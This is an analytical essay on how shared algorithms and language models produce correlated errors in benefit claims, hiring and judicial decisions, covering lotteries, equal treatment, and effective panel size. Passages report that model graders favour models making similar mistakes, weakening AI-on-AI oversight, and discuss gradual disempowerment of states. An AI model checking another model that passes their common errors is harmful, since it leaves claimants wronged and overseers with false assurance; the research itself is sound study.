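Hedden and Raghavan recognise an exception to their argument about numbers. If every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, people would be more likely to find a job when firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside for hiring because it assumes firms would create more jobs. They accept a similar point about film awards, since nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor.

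Most benefits work like the fixed threshold. Everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, and a wrongful refusal doesn't pass it to another claimant. If 1,000 people are entitled and the program applies a reading that is too harsh, it can refuse all 1,000. But averaged over all the readings a designer might choose, a program doesn't necessarily refuse more people than officials do. The difference arises when people who were refused try again.

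Suppose ten of the office's fifty officials apply the harsh reading, and a program's designer has a one in five chance of choosing it. If everybody claims once, the officials refuse about 200 people. The program refuses either nobody or all 1,000, an average of 200 as well. Now suppose anyone refused can claim again, up to three times in all, and a randomly chosen official decides each claim afresh. The officials would refuse only about 0.2³ × 1,000, or 8 people, all three times. Repeat claims don't change the program's decisions, so its average stays at 200.

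A claimant could apply to only one state, but having different officials decide claims gave her some of the variety in decisions that a job applicant gets from different employers. The British carer who rang repeatedly about averaging got different answers, and an American asylum applicant turned down by an officer can usually take the case to a judge. Letting officials override a program can restore some of this variety. But a second official may simply follow the first one's refusal, and not every scheme allows a fresh claim.

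Repeat attempts also help people who are not entitled. If each official wrongly accepts 20% of them, about 49% will succeed within three tries. An agency that wants to protect people from wrongful refusal can give them a careful second review instead of another random official, though the reviewer must not start from the same misreading as the first decision.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs applies more directly to public help that is rationed. Australia has a queue for home care, and Los Angeles scored homeless people who were competing for a limited number of flats. A scoring mistake changes who gets help first, but not the number of home care packages or flats.

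### Lotteries for scarce help

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that some rationed help should be allocated partly by lot. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between a right and a claim. A right settles what someone must receive. A claim is a reason of fairness to give someone something, and it must be weighed against other people's claims.

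Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. If a hospital always chooses the patient with the higher chance, the other can never get the kidney, although her claim is almost as strong. Broome recommends a lottery in which stronger claims have better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that this could be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than the other. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the strongest claimants outright and drawing lots among those near the cut-off.

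One test of partly random selection used Swiss records from 2003 and models that predicted who would still be unemployed after a year. If 1,000 people compete for 250 training places, the 125 with the highest predicted risk get a place, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125. When all the places went to the top quarter, about 63% of those chosen did stay unemployed for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places lowered this rate by only 0.8%.

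In separate simulations with several decision-makers, a lottery of this kind lowered expected benefit by about 2% and cut the share of people whom everybody rejected by more than 20%. The predictions were too rough to separate people near the cut-off reliably, so an agency would lose little by choosing among them at random. A lottery would also let the agency learn whether training helps people whom the model ranks slightly lower, which it can't find out if it never trains them.

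Officials' inconsistency is not a good substitute for a lottery. Jain and colleagues point out that human biases tend to concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. The Boston housing staff who found some applicants' files and lost others' gave better odds to the people they liked.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt Broome's view, noting that he gives no real argument that a somewhat weaker claim deserves any chance of help. They suggest that fairness may only require helping those with the strongest claims. Their objection is harder to defend near the cut-off in the Swiss data, where nobody could say with confidence whose claim was stronger.

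Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries everywhere. They say a criminal court has to judge each defendant separately, without comparing them. Entitlement to a benefit is similar. If the statute grants the woman with irregular wages 300 for each idle week, she has a right to it whatever anyone else receives.

### What several models can learn from one set of records

Creel and Hellman suggest a different kind of randomness, in which an employer keeps several good models and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Alice, and another identifies all except Juan. Switching between the models gives both Alice and Juan a chance, with almost no loss to the employer. But this works only if the models give different results for the same person.

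*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines how likely several models trained on the same records are to all be wrong about the same person. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified people with an unusual history. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including nobody from that group. All the models may then reject its members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900.

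The paper proves that some problems require this extra data whatever the training method, but many practical problems are easier. If a model's mistake depends mainly on random choices made during training, retraining on the same records can help. The paper shows that for certain stable training methods, the chance that every model is wrong about a person falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

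These proofs assume that the recorded answers are correct, which an agency can't take for granted when it trains models on its own past decisions. If NAV had trained a model this way before 2017, most of its records on stays abroad would have contained the wrong answer, and adding more records would have reinforced the mistake.

### Equal treatment under the law

The main objection to varying public decisions at random is that the law should treat people in the same circumstances alike. If an agency decided by lot whether to average wages, one woman might get 300 a week while a colleague with identical payslips got 250. The agency could explain the difference only by mentioning the draw.

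Creel and Hellman argue that the principle of treating like cases alike gives job applicants little to complain about. The principle may require an employer to apply its selection rule consistently, which an algorithm does. Even a lottery is consistent in a sense, since everybody enters the same draw. The principle may also require the rule itself to group similar people together, but whether two people are similar depends on the purpose of the selection, and in hiring the employer chooses that purpose.

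In a benefit scheme, the legislature decides the purpose and which facts matter. Two claimants with the same wages in the same weeks are alike under the statute, so equal treatment rules out a lottery between them. But it doesn't support the averaging program either. When the woman with irregular wages earns nothing in a week, the program pays her the same as a neighbour who earns a steady 200, although the statute treats their weeks differently. Consistent decisions are equal under the statute only if the program applies the law correctly.

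An agency may not know which reading is correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that averaging is wrong, and the question affects 1,000 people. If the agency applies one reading to everybody, either nobody or all 1,000 get the wrong amount. If it randomly assigns half of them to each reading, exactly 500 people get the wrong amount. The expected number of errors is 500 either way, but random assignment removes the risk of 1,000. It would probably also expose the problem sooner, because colleagues would compare their letters. But the agency would know from the start that it was paying half of the people the wrong amount.

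The agency could get the same information without treating anyone differently by calculating each claim under both readings and paying everyone under one of them. The second calculation would show who was affected and by how much, and the agency could take those results to a court. If it pays the lower amount in the meantime, claimants bear the cost of waiting for a ruling. Paying the higher amount shifts that cost to the treasury, which can usually wait more easily than a family that needs the money for rent.

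## Language models as the shared decision-maker

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text and writes answers based on the instructions and documents a user gives it. An agency can give one a statute and a claimant's file and ask for a decision with reasons. Nobody has to write a formula for the wage rule in advance, because the model interprets the words "in that week" again for each claim.

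### One model, varying answers

In the invented wage office, the averaging program treats all 1,000 claims with irregular wages the same way, but a language model might not. Suppose it tends to average wages when the employer's letter calls the job "regular", and otherwise counts them week by week. If 700 of the 1,000 letters use that word, 700 claimants lose 200 each and the other 300 get the right amount.

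These errors are less uniform than the program's but still have a common cause. The formula for caseworkers who follow a mistaken circular in a fraction f of cases also fits here, with f as the share of claims whose wording triggers the mistake. If there is a 20% chance that the model has this tendency and f is 0.7, the error correlation under the rule is 0.7 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.65, compared with 1 for the program.

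The variation makes errors easier to detect, since two women with the same shifts may again get different amounts and ask why. But it is unfair, because a claimant's payment depends on an employer's choice of words, which the statute doesn't mention. *LLMs in Court Risks and Governance of LLMs in Judicial Decision Making* reports similar sensitivity in GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA, whose conclusions on benchmark legal tasks varied materially with minor changes to the instructions and with the choice of model.

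Testing a language model takes more work than testing a fixed program, because the tester also has to vary the wording of each invented claim. If the wording that triggers an error appears in 70% of letters, five differently worded claims will almost certainly include it. If it appears in 2%, the tester needs about 150 claims for a 95% chance of including it.

A new version of the model can change every decision at once. Suppose the old version averaged wages in 50 of the 1,000 claims and the new one does so in 600. Wrong decisions then rise twelvefold on the day of the switch, even though the statute and the agency's instructions haven't changed. The agency can guard against this by first testing the new version on a fixed set of old claims. It should also record which version made each decision, or it may be unable to reproduce old decisions in a look-back. These points are inferred from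 how such models work, not from a recorded failure at an agency.

### Courts, agencies and the person who signs

*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes growing experimentation with language models in courts worldwide. In the arrangement it examines, a model helps write the judicial opinion, while a human judge keeps final control of the reasoning and responsibility for the decision.

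EU legislators took a similar position in the 2024 AI Act. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, quotes a recital that classes AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities interpret facts or apply the law, and that reserves the final decision for a human. Clerical tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, fall outside this category.

Corbo also describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a 2024 insurance case. Newsom disclosed his questions and the answers, and recommended that other judges do the same. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, although in some regions the word means a stocking cap. If every court relied on the same model, people who used the word in its regional sense could lose the same argument everywhere.

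The American state agencies that Ho, Martin and colleagues describe are closer to the wage office, since they are testing AI on benefit claims. Such trials can't show how often officials would accept a model's suggestions once they had hundreds to approve each week. Human approval protects claimants only if the official notices the model's mistakes, and the research on overrides found that some officials do this well and others badly.

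### How often different models make the same mistake

Corbo suggests asking several models and comparing their answers, as a guard against litigants trying to manipulate one of them. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using published results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

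Random choice is a weak baseline for how often models' wrong answers match, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also leaves out how often two models both get a question wrong. That rate is the important figure for benefit claims, because the answer is often yes or no, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

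Two models in the study, one sold by Google and the other by a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An agency that bought both could wrongly assume that their errors were independent.

The same researchers used 20 models to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure error. But it suggests that applying to several offices that use different models would help a claimant much less than if the offices decided independently.

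Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. The basic form of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%, so they would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 95%, the measure divides the extra 13 points of agreement by the maximum possible 18, giving 0.72. The full version also accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes,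 and the difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of this.

In a further test, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). An agency that used one model to check another's decisions would therefore risk approving mistakes that both models make.

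Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Some of the correlation arises because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with correlations in whether models answer correctly, though all three models did overestimate the chance of "yes".

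Spiro also tested whether human forecasters copied the models after ChatGPT appeared. On 179 questions that were open at the time, he detected no influence once he allowed for forecasts moving towards the truth. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled, and officials with less time per case might rely on a model more.

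### The effective number of judges

The variance formula for a caseload also applies when n judges decide the same case, with ρ now measuring how far one judge's error predicts another's. Correlation multiplies the variance of the share of judges who are wrong by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is worth only m independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

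*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six leading commercial models which of two responses to a prompt was better, then compared their choices with trusted labels.

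| Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Average member right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.18 | 68% | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, each asked in two ways | 0.18 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

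The panel with the fewest effective judges was right most often because its members were much more accurate. The effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel holds and doesn't predict its accuracy. An agency choosing a system should look at accuracy first, then use the correlation between models' errors to decide whether a second or third model is worth paying for. Extra models were hardly worth paying for in Kohli's test, where the best single model scored 71.8% and the panel of nine scored 72.0%.

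Voting can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 model configurations had a correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel beat every individual member. On a second dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote of their three leading models was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

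Changing the instructions did little to make the models' errors more independent. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the answers and added randomness, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. This is compatible with the finding that wording affects legal conclusions, because rewording can change individual answers while the models still err on the same cases.

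Using models from different companies also did little to reduce the correlation. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from two companies, and Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). The cause is not known. When Hossain and colleagues gave three open-weight models further training on preferences, a step many developers use, the correlation between the models fell slightly.

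Kohli estimates that ten human readers would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the same questions, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. This comparison favours people because the majority of human readers defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

### Language models beside human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent strongly. The human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to a Washington Post article quoted in the University of Chicago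 Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, contrasts "formalist" judging, which follows the rules strictly, with "realist" judging, which responds to fairness or sympathy. It adds that the judges' realism may show either their fallibility or their greater wisdom. A benefit office that used a formalist model would avoid favouritism. But if a statute left room for hardship and the model gave it too little weight, the same error would disadvantage everyone in hardship. GPT-4o is now an old model, and one simulated appeal is too little to establish how newer ones would decide.

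*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges on criminal sentences. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study concluded that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges.

The result is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose judges give 48 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12, while a model always gives 54. The model is closer to the average than a typical judge is. But if the right sentence is 36 months, the model's squared error is 18², or 324, while the judges' average squared error is 12² + 12², or 288. The benchmark can't reveal a bias that most judges share, and a model with a small additional bias in the same direction can be less accurate than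 they are.

### The argument that states would lose a check

*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* notes that much of this research assumes only a judge's decisions and reasons would need replacing. Human officials also object to instructions and sometimes refuse to carry them out.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and willing followers of the law. They contrast this with the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Officials use their own judgment when they apply the law, and members of the security forces can refuse orders.

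AI systems could take over much of this work, and governments would have ordinary reasons to let them. The systems may be cheaper and more consistent, rival states may adopt them, and, if successfully controlled, they don't take bribes or challenge orders on principle. Elections could continue, but governments might have less to lose by ignoring voters. Benefits might make the problem worse if AI replaced most paid work and the state supported everyone, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

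Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with power, but an official's objection is also evidence about whether the instruction is sound. Suppose head office tells the fifty officials in the wage office to average all wages, and each has a 5% chance of noticing that this is unlawful and objecting. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A single model with a 60% chance of noticing and objecting is twelve times as likely to object as any one official. But it still has a 40% chance of not objecting, and running it on 1,000 claims may not reduce that chance much.

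The calculation assumes that officials judge independently and that somebody listens to them. Neither was true at NAV. In New Zealand and Australia, staff raised the problem early, but this did not stop it. Some refusals are also harmful, as those of Boston's housing staff were.

| Step in the argument | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials sometimes question a wrong rule | Official reviews of cases in several countries |
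| Managers act on their questions | The same reviews, which mostly found that they did not |
| States that need people less serve them less | Comparisons between countries, such as rentier states |
| Replacing officials with models removes the warning | Extrapolation |
| Using several models would not restore it | Tests on exam questions and short texts, not benefit files |

Public administration therefore supports the claim that objections carry information, but it shows that agencies often waste that information. The step from automated benefit decisions to a state that no longer needs its people is much larger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government that automated its benefit office would still need taxpayers and voters.

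### Accuracy, testing and flagged doubt

The strongest reply to these worries is that models may make far fewer mistakes than officials. Better models share a larger proportion of their errors but can still share fewer errors in total. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the three leading models were each wrong about 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, two would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases. The open-weight models, when asked to compare the responses directly, were wrong about 34% of the time. Their correlation was 0.20, so two would both be wrong on about 16% of cases.

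A claimant would be better off with the leading models than with weaker ones, but a second opinion from another leading model would help less. When one is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. Tests on general tasks can't show whether models already beat officials on benefit claims.

An agency can also test a model before using it by submitting thousands of invented claims, rewording them, and trying a rule with and without the circular that interprets it. The expected answers still have to come from a person who has read the statute, because another model may share the mistake.

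Kohli's results suggest that disagreement between models is also a useful way to flag doubtful cases for an official. The nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If an agency sent every disagreement to a person who always corrected the errors, it would catch about 90% of the panel's errors but would have to review 68% of all cases. About 29 wrong answers would remain among the unanimous ones, whereas almost none would remain if the models' errors were independent.

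A single model can instead report its confidence, and Kohli cites work by Jung and colleagues that uses this to decide which cases go to a person. This helps only if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. A model that has misread "in that week" may report the same confidence for all 1,000 claims. An agency could check by running the model on old claims for which a tribunal has already settled the right answer, and counting how many of its mistakes were flagged for a person to review.
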